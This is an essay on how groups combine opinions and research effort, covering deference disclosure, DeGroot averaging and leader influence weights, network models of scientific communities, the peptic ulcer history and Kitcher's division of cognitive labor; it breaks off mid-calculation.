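Much of what people say in a group comes from someone else, which is fine if listeners can tell. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022) discusses forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, which people interested in AI often ask one another for. Clarke suspected that few people who give a date have worked it out themselves, and that everyone treats the others' dates as independent when they may all come from the same ten or so people. The dates would then seem much better supported than they are, and groups of friends would converge on similar ones for no good reason. This was Clarke's impression, not a measurement, but Eyster and Rabin modeled the same error.

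Clarke proposed that people who haven't formed their own view should say whom they are deferring to, and how, instead of just giving a year. He also proposed that anyone who asks for a forecast should ask how the other person arrived at it. Two of his sample answers are more useful to a listener than "2040". In one, the speaker has spent half an hour putting her own numbers into a published forecasting model and doesn't know whether she accepts its assumptions. In the other, the speaker has no independent view and doesn't know whom to trust.

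*Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), by the blogger TsviBT, extends this into a longer set of rules. A person who passes on an idea should say where she got it, which prevents double counting and lets listeners discard the idea if they know the source was wrong. She should also separate what she is adding from what she is repeating. For example, someone who says that alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) is hard might explain that she hasn't tried it, but that the experts whose writing makes sense to her all say so. Her own contribution is her judgment about whose writing makes sense. If she changed her probability after hearing others, she should also give her earlier one. When challenged on a view she can't defend, she can name the person she relies on and invite the challenger to argue with that person instead.

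A manager could turn these rules into four questions for each member to answer in writing:

- What did you think before you heard anyone else's view, and how likely did you think it was?
- What evidence did you check yourself, and how strongly does it point one way?
- Whose conclusions have you relied on?
- What do you think now?

The answers to the first two questions go into the group's estimate, while the third shows where to look for overlap. A member should act on the last answer.

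TsviBT admits that people rarely say where their opinions came from. Keeping track of sources takes effort, and people like to sound as if they had worked things out for themselves. Members will hide their deference if admitting it makes them look lazy, so the group has to treat "I'm going by what Carol says" as a respectable answer. The group also needs some members who have formed their own opinions. *Dangers of deference* (2022) warns that people who expect to defer look for less information, and that opinions taken from others come without the details needed to update them when new evidence arrives.

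Disclosure could itself start a cascade. According to the same post, these problems get worse when people choose whom to follow by looking at whom others already follow. If ten people announce in turn that they defer to Carol, the eleventh may defer to her just because they did. The group can avoid this by collecting the names privately, along with the first estimates, and showing them to everyone only after all the answers are in.

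## Limiting the weight that leaders carry in a group's opinion

Even if everyone writes down a private estimate first, discussion can give one person's estimate far more weight than anyone intended. A person's influence weight is the share of the group's final opinion that comes from their initial one. The weights of all members add up to 1, so in a group of 100 equally influential members, each has a weight of 0.01.

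### How repeated averaging creates leaders

Most research on influence weights uses a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In each round, every member replaces her estimate with a weighted average of her own latest estimate and those of the people she listens to. She uses the same weights every time. If every member's opinion can reach every other member, directly or through others, the estimates normally converge on a single number.

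Suppose a laboratory's director thinks a project will take 20 months, while the estimates of her 99 researchers average 10. In each round, every researcher moves a tenth of the way toward the director's latest estimate, and she moves a tenth of the way toward their average. After one round she says 19 and they average 11. After ten rounds the figures are 15.5 and 14.5, and eventually everyone says 15. The director's first estimate gets half the weight in the final one, although each researcher gave her only a tenth of the weight in each round.

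The first round of averaging may be sensible. The researchers go wrong by applying the same weights again to opinions that already reflect one another, so they count the director's estimate repeatedly, much as Eyster and Rabin's diners did. The model leaves out the possibility that real people may stop listening or find new evidence. But *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021) cites several experiments in which people behaved more like DeGroot's averagers than like perfectly rational people.

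A member's influence depends on who listens to her and how influential those listeners are. To calculate it, multiply each listener's influence by the weight that listener gives her, and add up the results, including the weight she gives herself. (Google's original ranking of web pages used the same idea, with links in place of attention.) In the laboratory, let *a* be the weight each researcher gives the director and *b* the weight she gives the researchers as a group. Her influence *w* must satisfy *w* = *w*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *w*)*a*, which gives:

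director's influence weight = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The number of researchers doesn't appear in this formula, so hiring more of them won't reduce her influence. She can reduce it by listening to them more, but even if she adopts their average in every round (*b* = 1), she keeps a weight of 0.1 / 1.1, or 9 percent. To bring it lower, the researchers have to give her less weight.

### When a large group finds the truth

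In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2007) studied groups whose members repeatedly average their opinions with those of others. They assumed that members' first estimates are independent and right on average, and that nobody's errors are vanishingly small. They proved that, as such a group grows, its final opinion converges on the truth if and only if the weight of its most influential member shrinks to zero.

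The proof is short. If each first estimate has an error variance of σ², the final opinion has a variance of σ² times the sum of the squared influence weights. Dividing σ² by that variance gives the effective number of judgments:

effective number of judgments = 1 / (sum of squared influence weights)

If the largest weight is *s*, the sum of the squared weights is at least *s*², because it includes *s*² itself. It is at most *s*, because each member's squared weight is no more than *s* times that member's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The sum therefore shrinks to zero exactly when *s* does. The effective number of independent judgments lies between 1/*s* and 1/*s*², so if one leader has a weight of 0.3, the group is worth at most about 11.1 independent judgments, however many followers it has.

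| Who has the weight | Effective number, 100 members | Effective number, 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 100 | 10,000 |
| One leader with 0.1 | 55 | 99 |
| One leader with 0.3 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| One leader with 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Three leaders with 0.3 each | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Ten leaders with 0.09 each | 12.3 | 12.3 |

These figures assume that members' first errors are unrelated. If the errors of every two members have a correlation of 0.1, 100 equally weighted members are worth only 9.2 independent judgments, and giving one of them a weight of 0.3 reduces that to 5.4. The theorem doesn't cover shared bias either.

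Golub and Jackson also warn about small prominent groups, to which everyone else gives at least some minimum share of attention, directly or through others. If such a group stays small while the population grows, the population won't reliably find the truth. Suppose the right answer is 0, the prominent few all say 1, and everyone else says 0. After one round, everyone else has moved at least some fixed distance from the truth. Only the prominent few could bring them all the way back, but a group with that much influence could also have led them astray at the start.

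A manager who counts only how many people consult each member of a group can badly underestimate a member's influence. In a long chain, suppose each person gives 90 percent of the weight to the opinion of the person before her and 10 percent to that of the person after. The first person has nobody before her, so she gives the 90 percent to her own opinion. Only one other person listens to her directly, yet her first estimate accounts for 89 percent of the chain's final opinion.

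Leaders do less damage to a group's accuracy when there are many of them, each with a different following, and when they listen widely themselves. How fast a group agrees doesn't show how accurate it is, since a group reaches agreement in one round whether its members weigh everyone's opinion equally or all copy the director.

### How much weight an expert deserves

Leaders often know more than their followers, and a group that ignored this would waste that knowledge. Golub and Jackson make an exception for leaders whose information dominates everyone else's. The best weight for a leader's opinion depends on how much more accurate the leader is than the followers.

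Suppose members' errors are independent and average zero, but have different variances. Moving a sliver of weight from one member to another changes the variance of the group's estimate in proportion to the difference between their values of weight × variance. When the weights are at their best, no such move can help, so weight × variance must be the same for everybody. Each member's weight should therefore be proportional to 1 / variance, which statisticians call precision. If a leader's error variance is *K* times smaller than that of each of the other *n* − 1 members, then:

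best weight for the leader = *K* / (*K* + *n* − 1)

A leader whose error variance is a tenth of the others' typically misses by about a third as much as they do. In a group of 100 she deserves 10 / 109, or about 9 percent. That is ten times what anyone else gets, but far less than leaders easily acquire through repeated averaging. Here is how accurate the group is if it gives her other weights, measured by the number of ordinary members whose independent estimates would do as well:

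| Leader's weight | Ordinary members the group is worth |
|---|---|
| 1% (equal weights) | 101 |
| 9% (best) | 109 |
| 30% | 72 |
| 50% | 36 |
| 100% | 10 |

Suppose a leader in a group of 100 has a tenth of the error variance of each other member, and everyone's errors are independent. Giving her too little weight reduces the group's accuracy only slightly. If her weight exceeds about 17 percent, the group would be more accurate if it weighted everyone equally. Her error variance would have to be about 42 times smaller than the others' to justify a weight of 30 percent. In a team of ten, the same leader should get 10 / 19 of the weight, or 53 percent, so small teams have good reason to rely heavily on an expert.

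The leader should get more weight if the followers' errors are correlated with one another but not with hers, because the 99 followers then count in the formula only as their effective number. With a correlation of 0.02, they are worth about 33 independent people, and her best weight rises from 9 to 23 percent. It rises to 52 percent with a correlation of 0.1 and to 75 percent with 0.3. A weight of 30 percent, which looked excessive when the followers were independent, is about right with a correlation of just 0.03. Real groups often have correlations well above that, so a manager can't condemn a leader's influence merely because it is large.

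How much weight a leader should get depends on why the followers' estimates are correlated. An outsider with better information deserves extra weight if the followers' estimates are alike because they used the same textbooks. But if the estimates are alike because the followers have already moved toward the leader, they already include her estimate, and giving her extra weight counts it again. Suppose that 99 otherwise independent members each move 9 percent of the way toward her estimate before reporting, and the organizer then gives her the recommended 9 percent. Her total weight is then about 17 percent, which eliminates the benefit of having an expert.

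The group also has to know how much more accurate she is on this kind of question. It can estimate the number *K* from past errors, if it has enough of them, but not from a title or a reputation.

### An experiment with and without a central person

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested what happens when one person has much more influence than others for no good reason. They recruited 1,360 people online and paid them for accurate estimates of quantities such as the calories in a meal, the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone answered each question three times.

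In 13 groups of forty, each person had four contacts and saw the average of their answers before revising. In another 13, one randomly chosen person at the center saw the average of the other 39 answers, and the others saw only hers. Eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. If people in the second kind of group kept averaging indefinitely, and all put the same weight on their own answers, the central person would end up with half the influence.

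The table gives the error of each group's average, in units of the standard deviation of people's first answers:

| Groups | Error of first answers | Error of final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four contacts each | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Central person, pulling toward the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Central person, pulling away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The average error fell in 12 of the 13 groups whose members all had the same number of contacts. In the centralized groups, the outcome depended on whether the central person's estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth. If the truth is 100 and the group's average is 90, a central person who says 120 is less accurate than the group but still pulls the average toward the truth. The central person pulled the group toward the truth on 30 questions and away from it on 27, so the centralized groups didn't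 reliably improve. The central people themselves became more accurate, because each heard from 39 others.

Equal averaging alone can't explain why the groups with equal contacts improved, because it would have left their averages unchanged. The more accurate people changed their answers less, even after the researchers allowed for how far each person's answer was from her contacts' answers. In DeGroot's model, people who change their answers less gain influence, so the more accurate people gained some. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* reports the same pattern among clinicians, with the less accurate ones revising their assessments more. But a group can't count on this pattern, because a leader who is confident and wrong gains influence in the same way.

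In the dissertation *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) argues that the Zurich experiment of Lorenz and colleagues found no significant improvement because it had too few participants to detect one. This is plausible, since the improvement was small even here.

Because the experiment assigned people to central positions at random, it can't show how a group does under a leader who has earned her position. It does show how hard it can be to identify such a leader. A person's error on one type of question barely predicted her error on another, with average correlations of 0.04 and 0.03 in the two sets of questions. Professional skill probably carries over better than skill at counting candies, but a single impressive success is still weak evidence that someone will judge other questions well.

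Concentrated influence can help even when nobody knows more than anyone else. Almaatouq and colleagues found that it was associated with smaller errors on questions where a few people's first guesses were far too high, and with larger errors where the guesses followed a bell curve. A person picked at random is unlikely to have made one of the extreme guesses, so giving that person extra weight reduces the effect of those guesses on the average. An organizer can get much the same protection by using the median, without giving anyone extra weight.

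### When most people start without an opinion

DeGroot's model gives everyone an opinion at the start, but on a new or technical question, most members of a group have none until somebody tells them about it. Banerjee and colleagues therefore have members with no opinion stay silent until they hear one, which they then adopt. If several opinions arrive together, these members adopt the average. Once they have an opinion, they average like everyone else.

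An informed person's influence then depends mainly on how many people hear about the question from her first, and well-connected listeners count for more. Suppose five members of a group of 100 have studied a question. One of them is the first to tell most of her colleagues, so 60 people, including her, start with her opinion, and 10 start with each of the other four opinions. If everyone has the same number of contacts, her opinion has a weight of roughly 0.6 and the others roughly 0.1 each. The five informed opinions are then worth only about 2.5 equally weighted ones, although someone counting heads would think 100 people had considered the question.

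In extreme cases one person's opinion determines the group's, even though nobody has unusually many contacts. Banerjee and colleagues describe a huge ring of people, joined by spokes to a branching network in the middle, in which nobody has more than three contacts. A few informed people sit at random places, almost certainly on the ring. The opinion of whoever is nearest a spoke reaches the middle first, then travels out along the other spokes before the other informed people's opinions have spread far. As the network grows, that person's weight in the group's opinion approaches 1. If everyone in the same network had started with an opinion, Golub and Jackson's condition would have held and the group would have found the truth.

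Real networks are less extreme. Banerjee and colleagues simulated the process on maps of who gives advice to whom in 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, with between 2 and 30 informed households placed at random. On average, the final opinion was equivalent to 22.4 percent fewer independent judgments than there were informed households. When they placed 20 informed households in only three neighborhoods, the loss rose to 34.4 percent, leaving the equivalent of about 13 independent judgments. Households in the middle of a cluster had few uninformed neighbors to tell, so their knowledge hardly spread. Because the opinions were simulated, these figures illustrate the problem but don't measure what villagers believed.

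A manager who raises a new question can avoid much of this by sending everyone estimates from several informed people at the same time, preferably people from different parts of the organization. She should also let people who haven't studied the question answer "no opinion".

### Measuring and limiting a leader's weight

A group that keeps its members' first estimates can roughly measure a leader's influence. In the laboratory example, the researchers began 10 months below the director and ended 5 months closer to her first estimate, closing half the gap. If they close about half the gap on many questions, her weight is probably near 0.5. The measure is crude because people may also move toward her when they discover evidence she already had, so it helps to ask them why they moved.

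The surest way to limit a leader's weight is to collect everyone's first estimates privately and combine them using fixed weights, so that discussion can't change how much each estimate counts. If the group wants to use what people learn in discussion, the leader can speak last.

A summary that everyone reads can also concentrate influence. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds to DeGroot's model an AI system that averages members' current opinions and reports the result back to all of them. The system starts with no opinion, but it raises the influence of the people whose opinions it draws on most. If it updates fast enough, almost no way of weighting members' opinions improves accuracy across the whole range of networks studied. Accuracy does improve with separate summaries for different topics, each drawn from people who know about that topic.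 The mathematics would be the same if a person wrote the summary, so a large laboratory with one weekly digest of everybody's views might do better with several on different topics.

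## Choosing how much researchers should learn from each other

Researchers share results as well as opinions. Seeing more data should improve their judgment, but sharing results can also do harm, because researchers use them to decide what to work on. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues showed that a few unlucky results can leave a group that shares them with an inferior theory forever.

### A choice between two treatments

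Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, studied this problem with a model that he took from two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Medical researchers have an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with her own estimate of the chance that the new one is better. The same steps then repeat:

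1. Each researcher uses the treatment she thinks is better.
2. She sees her own results and those of her contacts.
3. She updates her estimate by Bayes' rule. Results from the old treatment tell her nothing, because she already knows how well it works.
4. If she now thinks the new treatment is probably worse, she drops it. Only her contacts' results can bring her back.

The process ends when everyone is more than 99.99 percent sure that the new treatment is better, or when everyone uses the old one. In the second case no more evidence can arrive, so a mistake is permanent.

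Zollman gives an example with four researchers. C and D think the new treatment is probably better, so they test it. It really is better, but both get a result that is 1.5 times as likely if it is worse. Two such results in a row are not strange. They happen 16 percent of the time. If everyone sees both results, their estimates change as follows:

| Researcher | Chance that the new treatment is better, before | After seeing both results |
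|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

Everyone is now below 50 percent, so nobody will test the new treatment again. If D had seen only her own result, she would have been at 56 percent and run another test.

The example extends past the first round if we assume that every later test is equally informative. If all four researchers share every result, there is a 44 percent chance that they eventually abandon the better treatment permanently. If C and D share nothing, the chance that both abandon it is only 30 percent, because each has to be unlucky separately. But then A and B never hear of any good results, and they keep using the worse treatment forever. The group needs enough contact for a discovery to spread, but not so much that one unlucky run of results reaches everybody at once.

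### Sparse and dense networks

Bala and Goyal proved that, under mild assumptions, an infinitely long line of people who each see only their two neighbors' results always finds the better option. If everyone also sees the results of the same few people, a "royal family", the line may not find it.

Zollman used simulations to test whether something similar happens in small groups. He compared a circle, a wheel and a complete network. In the circle, each researcher has two contacts. The wheel adds one person who is in contact with everyone, and in the complete network everyone is in contact with everyone else. He ran 10,000 simulations of each network at each group size. The circle found the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. When they succeeded, the complete network was by far the fastest and the circle was the slowest.

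He then simulated every possible network of three to six people. In the six-person networks, the best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and lower density was better. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that losing any one would have split them in two. The five fastest were missing at most three of the possible links. How unequally the links were distributed made no difference, so the wheel did worse than the circle because it had more links, not because it had someone at the center. A central person is dangerous when people average opinions, because her opinion counts too often, but here the danger is that everyone reacts to the same results.

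Zollman also compared the complete six-person network with the most reliable one. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed treatment in the complete network as in the other. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round.

The reliability of a complete network depends on its most optimistic member. Everyone sees the same results, so she is the last to give up on the new treatment. Suppose she starts out thinking the odds are 4 to 1 that the new treatment is better. She will drop it only if the accumulated results point the other way by more than 4 to 1. If the new treatment is better, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 4. In Zollman's simulations, starting estimates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, so a complete group of six should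 fail at most 19 percent of the time on average, and a complete group of 100 at most 1 percent. A large group is fairly safe however much its members communicate, because it almost certainly contains somebody who is very hard to discourage.

### Stubbornness as a substitute for distance

In 2010 Zollman published a second version of the model, in which nobody knows either treatment's success rate in advance. Each researcher starts as if she had already seen some successes and failures with each treatment. The larger these imaginary records are, the more real patients it takes to change her mind. When the records held at most four successes and four failures, the circle again did best and the complete network worst.

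Zollman then made the researchers in groups of seven more stubborn by enlarging the records. Each researcher treated 1,000 real patients a round. When the records could contain up to about 3,000 successes and 3,000 failures, all three networks did about equally well. With still larger records, the order reversed and the complete network was clearly the best.

Stubborn researchers keep testing a treatment through a run of bad results, so there is no need to limit how many bad results they share with one another. They change their minds only after seeing a great deal of evidence, which a dense network supplies. Stubborn researchers with few contacts often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as failure.

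Successful groups shared what he called transient diversity, meaning that they pursued several approaches long enough to test them and then settled on the best one. Limited contact between researchers or stubborn researchers can provide this diversity, but a group with both may never settle.

### When fewer contacts help

The two treatments in Zollman's simulations were very hard to tell apart. One worked 50 percent of the time and the other 50.1 percent, so a batch of 1,000 patients favored the better one only about 51 percent of the time. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reports reruns of the 2007 model with many other settings. In groups of six, the circle's advantage over the complete network fell to about two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 percent of the time. At 53 percent the advantage was effectively zero,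 because a batch of 1,000 patients then favors the better treatment 97 percent of the time and misleading results rarely continue long enough to mislead anyone.

The advantage also shrank when researchers treated more patients between meetings and when groups were large. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better treatment 99.12 percent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The circle found it every time but took 1,977 rounds, a delay few research managers would accept to remove a failure rate of less than 1 percent.

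Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that cutting communication is poor advice. A group would have to know beforehand that its problem was hard enough for this to help. That depends on how much better one approach is than another, which is what the group is trying to find out. Sparse contact also helps only when good data are scarce, which is when researchers most need their colleagues' results. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend adding people or collecting more data per round. If that isn't possible, they suggest that researchers sometimes work on an approach other than the one that currently looks best.

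This last remedy works well in the four-person example, and it doesn't require anyone to hide results. If C and D agree to run 20 tests each before anyone makes a decision, and everyone sees all 40 results, the chance that the group permanently abandons the better treatment falls from 44 percent to 13 percent. The drawback is that if the new treatment is worse, C and D have to keep using it long after they would otherwise have stopped.

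In other models, the result depends heavily on how researchers choose their work. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman simulated groups of eight researchers who usually picked the option with the best record but sometimes tried the other one. In the versions that Rosenstock and colleagues reran, the circle did better than the complete network when researchers tried the other option 5 percent of the time, and worse when they did so 35 percent of the time. Both differences shrank as the problem became easier. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed Zollman's assumptions differently, for instance by having researchers switch only after the rival option had looked better for several rounds. They found that the effect of connectedness varied too much with the assumptions to support a general rule.

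### Agreeing without doing the same work

In Zollman's model, a researcher who comes to think that a treatment is worse stops testing it. *The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, separated what researchers believe from what they work on. They simulated groups of 3 to 12 researchers who all saw one another's data. In some groups, members also averaged their estimates after every round, as many philosophers recommend when equally well-informed people disagree. In other groups, members kept their own estimates.

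When all researchers worked on the option they thought was best, the groups that averaged did significantly worse, because after averaging their members all had the same estimates and so tested the same option. This disadvantage disappeared when researchers tried the less favored option in one round out of 200. In a third version, where researchers waited before switching options, groups that averaged still did worse with a wait of ten rounds. With a wait of fifty rounds the gap was small, and groups of ten succeeded 93.1 percent of the time if they averaged and 95.7 percent if they didn't.

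So a research group can agree on which approach is most promising without much harm, as long as some members keep testing the other approaches. This makes it easier to do good research while deferring to the group's judgment. A junior researcher can accept her colleagues' view that her project will probably fail and still have a good reason to finish it.

Agreement can also be useful. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates a dispute from eighteenth-century chemistry. One theory held that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, so things should get lighter when they burn. The other held that burning things take up oxygen, which makes them heavier. Each simulated chemist had a set of predictions for each theory and a probability that it was right. Eight of them could observe only changes in weight, which distinguished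 the theories. Another eight could observe only how much gas a reaction absorbed, which gave them no way to tell which theory was right.

When the two groups shared only the details of what each theory predicted, the gas observers kept favoring phlogiston while the weight observers favored oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favored each theory, both groups came to favor oxygen. In another test, four chemists saw clear evidence of a change and twenty saw almost none. The twenty switched to the right theory within the simulation's 600 rounds only if the chemists shared which theory they favored.

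The simulated chemists could agree early and lose nothing because they couldn't choose their experiments, so evidence about both theories kept arriving whatever they believed. Their result is therefore compatible with the finding that sharing conclusions does harm. Hallgren and colleagues say that their results don't establish that keeping several theories in mind improves discovery. Together, the two models suggest that a group should worry about sharing conclusions to the extent that its members use them to choose their next experiments. A committee that reads reports from a fixed set of instruments can share freely, but a laboratory whose members pick their own projects needs some arrangement that keeps the unpopular projects going.

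### Copying theories that look successful

Researchers copy methods and theories too, usually from colleagues who seem to be doing well. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) simulated communities of 20 to 200 scientists who explored an artificial world, built theories of it, exchanged data, and copied parts of one another's theories. The simulated scientists could judge a theory only by how well it fitted the data they had, but Louis and Dubova could also check how well it fitted the rest of the artificial world.

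Theories looked better than they were in every kind of community, even those with no copying, and the gap between apparent and actual quality grew as the world became more complicated. Across 2,301 simulations, when members had a stronger preference for copying apparently successful theories, the worst quarter of theories tended to be better (a correlation of 0.36) and the best quarter worse (−0.57). The average theory hardly changed. In typical communities, the error for the worst quarter was 114 with a strong preference and 168 without it, while the error for the best quarter was 88 with it and 68 without it.

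Whether a group should accept losing its best ideas along with its worst depends on the group's purpose. A hospital that wants all its doctors to be competent benefits from losing its worst methods. A research field can tolerate many bad theories if it finds one very good one, so losing the best theories matters more to the field.

Louis and Dubova used a computer search to find the habits that made theories look as successful as possible. The result was a strong preference for copying success and the most flexible theories available. Flexible theories are good at fitting accidents in the data, and the actual quality of the theories fell. These simulations used small neural networks as theories, so the percentages can't be applied to a real field such as chemistry. But the mechanism requires only that researchers can't fully check their theories and that they copy the ones that look best,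 and both are true in most fields.

### The peptic ulcer case

Zollman's historical example of too much communication is the search for the cause of peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. From the late nineteenth century, some researchers blamed bacteria and others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people and found no bacteria living there, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. On Zollman's account, nearly everyone believed him, dropped the bacterial theory, and spent about thirty years looking for better ways to control acid.

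A few people carried on. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, but couldn't get his results published and was fined by the authorities. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren saw the bacteria in a human stomach. His colleague Barry Marshall, frustrated that nobody believed them, drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes most ulcers. Zollman suggested that the field might have discovered this sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study, or if more had been too stubborn to accept it.

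Philosophers came to use the story as a standard example, but it may be wrong about Palmer. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) used computerized text analysis on English-language research from the ten years before his study. They concluded that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory before he did the study.

Researchers had several reasons to doubt the bacterial theory. In the early twentieth century two researchers had each linked a particular bacterium to ulcers, but others had failed to repeat their results. One of the two, Edward Rosenow, thought the harmful bacteria lived in and around the mouth, and he recommended removing the infected tissue by surgery. Critics pointed out that it was impossible to remove every such infection and that people could live with them in perfect health. Meanwhile, surgeons were getting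 good results by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and many doctors had come to think that ulcers had several causes, including stress. Palmer even cited an earlier paper warning that the stain he used was unsuitable. Nobody raised the problem, which suggests that few researchers still took the bacterial theory seriously.

Radomski and colleagues conclude that the case doesn't illustrate the harm of too much communication, and that other historical examples may be hard to find. That seems right, although part of Zollman's account is still correct. The early bacteriologists tested the wrong microbes, and their failures discouraged people from looking for the right one, so the field did drop a good idea after misleading results. But there is no evidence that it would have done better if researchers had read less of one another's work.

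### Experiments with people

Several experiments have given groups of volunteers a search problem and varied how much they could see of one another's attempts. One can picture such a problem as a landscape in which each place is a possible solution and its height is the solution's quality. Anyone who keeps climbing will reach the top if there is only one hill, but on a rugged landscape, which has many, climbers get stuck on minor hills. A group whose members all rush to the highest hill found so far may then miss the best one.

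Computer simulations had suggested that on rugged landscapes groups do better when information spreads slowly. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested this in 2012 with 256 online experiments, in which groups of 16 people searched a map for hidden oil. Each player could see the results of a few others, and the networks differed in how quickly a discovery could reach everyone. The landscape was of the kind that was supposed to favor slow networks, but the fast networks did better.

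*Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025), a recent survey of the field, lists this study among several in which limiting information sometimes improved a group's performance by encouraging more varied behavior. The study's main result was the opposite, so the experimental support is more mixed than Zollman's summary implies. The result probably differs from the simulations partly because real people don't all abandon their own search as soon as a neighbor does better. If they keep exploring, as the researchers in Kummerfeld and Zollman's model did at the higher setting, fast communication does little to reduce the variety of what they try.

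In 2018 Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer varied how often people communicated rather than how many contacts they had. Groups of three tried to find the shortest route through a set of cities. People who never saw one another's routes often found the best one, but their average route was poor. People who always saw the others' routes had better average routes but found the best one less often. People who saw them only now and then had good average routes and also found the best one often. They improved most when they saw the others' routes after a period of working alone.

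That arrangement is more attractive than a permanently sparse network, since everybody eventually sees everything. But the puzzle was unusually favorable to it, because anyone can measure two routes and see which is shorter. In most research nobody can do that, and a group that comes together after six months apart may adopt the result that looks best, the habit Louis and Dubova warn about. It would be safer for such a group to share data and criticism at its meetings and let each team continue with its own approach.

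### Practical ways to keep alternatives alive

Simulations have revealed many ways to keep a community from settling too soon. Besides sparse contact and stubbornness, Zollman mentions ignoring part of the community and confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already believes. All of them slow the group down, and some can split it permanently into camps. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared five possible remedies, including larger communities and different ways of learning from evidence, and found that gains in accuracy often require a lot of resources.

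A mechanism that helps in a simulation isn't necessarily a sensible policy. In a 2023 discussion that Zollman cites, the philosophers Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor sort these mechanisms by whether a real community could or should use them. They advise against promoting confirmation bias or stubbornness, because a little of either helps in the models but a lot does serious damage, and nobody knows how to give scientists the right amount. They also reject a general reduction in communication, partly for the reasons Rosenstock and colleagues give and partly because openness is valuable in itself.

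Researchers can also be separated temporarily. When astronomers made the first image of a black hole with the Event Horizon Telescope, four teams worked on the data in isolation, using different methods, and compared their pictures only at the end. The similarity of the pictures was good evidence that they were accurate, because no team could have copied another's mistake. However, the teams were checking one result rather than pursuing four rival theories.

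For that purpose, Wu and O'Connor put more trust in funding. A researcher who works on an unpopular approach bears the risk herself, while everyone benefits from what she learns, so too few people will volunteer. A funder can pay for some of this work, protect laboratories that would be expensive to restart, and compensate people for the lower chance of a discovery. If experts disagree about which approaches are promising, the funder can reject the clearly bad proposals and choose among the rest by lottery. Deciding how many people should work on each approach requires a separate calculation.

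In medicine, ethics also limits how far researchers can go to preserve diversity. Doctors may normally enroll patients in a trial only if there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better, so they can't keep giving people a treatment that everyone believes is inferior. If experts honestly disagree, a funder can support doctors on each side to test the treatment they prefer.

The head of a laboratory can do much of this without control over funding. She can decide in advance how much evidence a project must produce before anyone may cancel it, as C and D did when they agreed to run 20 tests each. She can have teams share all data immediately but ask them to wait several weeks before changing direction because of another team's success. When the laboratory drops an approach, she can write down which results led to the decision and what would justify reopening it. If those results later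 turn out to depend on an unsuitable stain, the laboratory will know which decision to reconsider.

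## Spreading researchers over rival approaches

When a community keeps an unpopular approach alive, fewer people are left to work on the favored one. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, was one of the first philosophers to ask how many people should work on the unpopular one. He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist who uses X-rays is more likely to succeed, so all the chemists use them. But only model building can reveal this molecule's structure, so the community never finds it.

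Each chemist made a sensible choice, but they all chose the same approach. The community needs only one success, so each extra person's value depends on how much they raise the chance that someone succeeds. The hundredth chemist to study the photographs adds almost nothing to that chance, while the first to build models may add a lot.

Kitcher thinks the same is true of theories. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had what looked like proof that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from their persistence, even if du Toit was being unreasonable.

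Kitcher argues that a scientist who only wants true beliefs for herself has no reason to develop a theory she thinks is probably false, unless she considers what her colleagues are already doing. This is his answer to the possible objection that scientists can believe one theory and work on another.

### Ten researchers and two approaches

Suppose ten researchers can choose between two approaches to a problem. Approach A has a 60 percent chance of being workable, and approach B has a 30 percent chance. If an approach is workable, each person on it independently has a 30 percent chance of making it work, so the chance that all *n* of them miss is 0.7^*n*. With *n* people on A and *m* on B:

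chance that A succeeds = 0.6 × (1 − 0.7^*n*)

chance that B succeeds = 0.3 × (1 − 0.7^*m*)

The first person on A adds 18 percentage points to its chance of success, but the tenth adds only 0.7. If that tenth person works on B instead, B has a 9 percent chance of success. This helps only when A fails, which happens 42 percent of the time, so it is worth 3.8 points to the group. The best split depends on how the two approaches' prospects are related:

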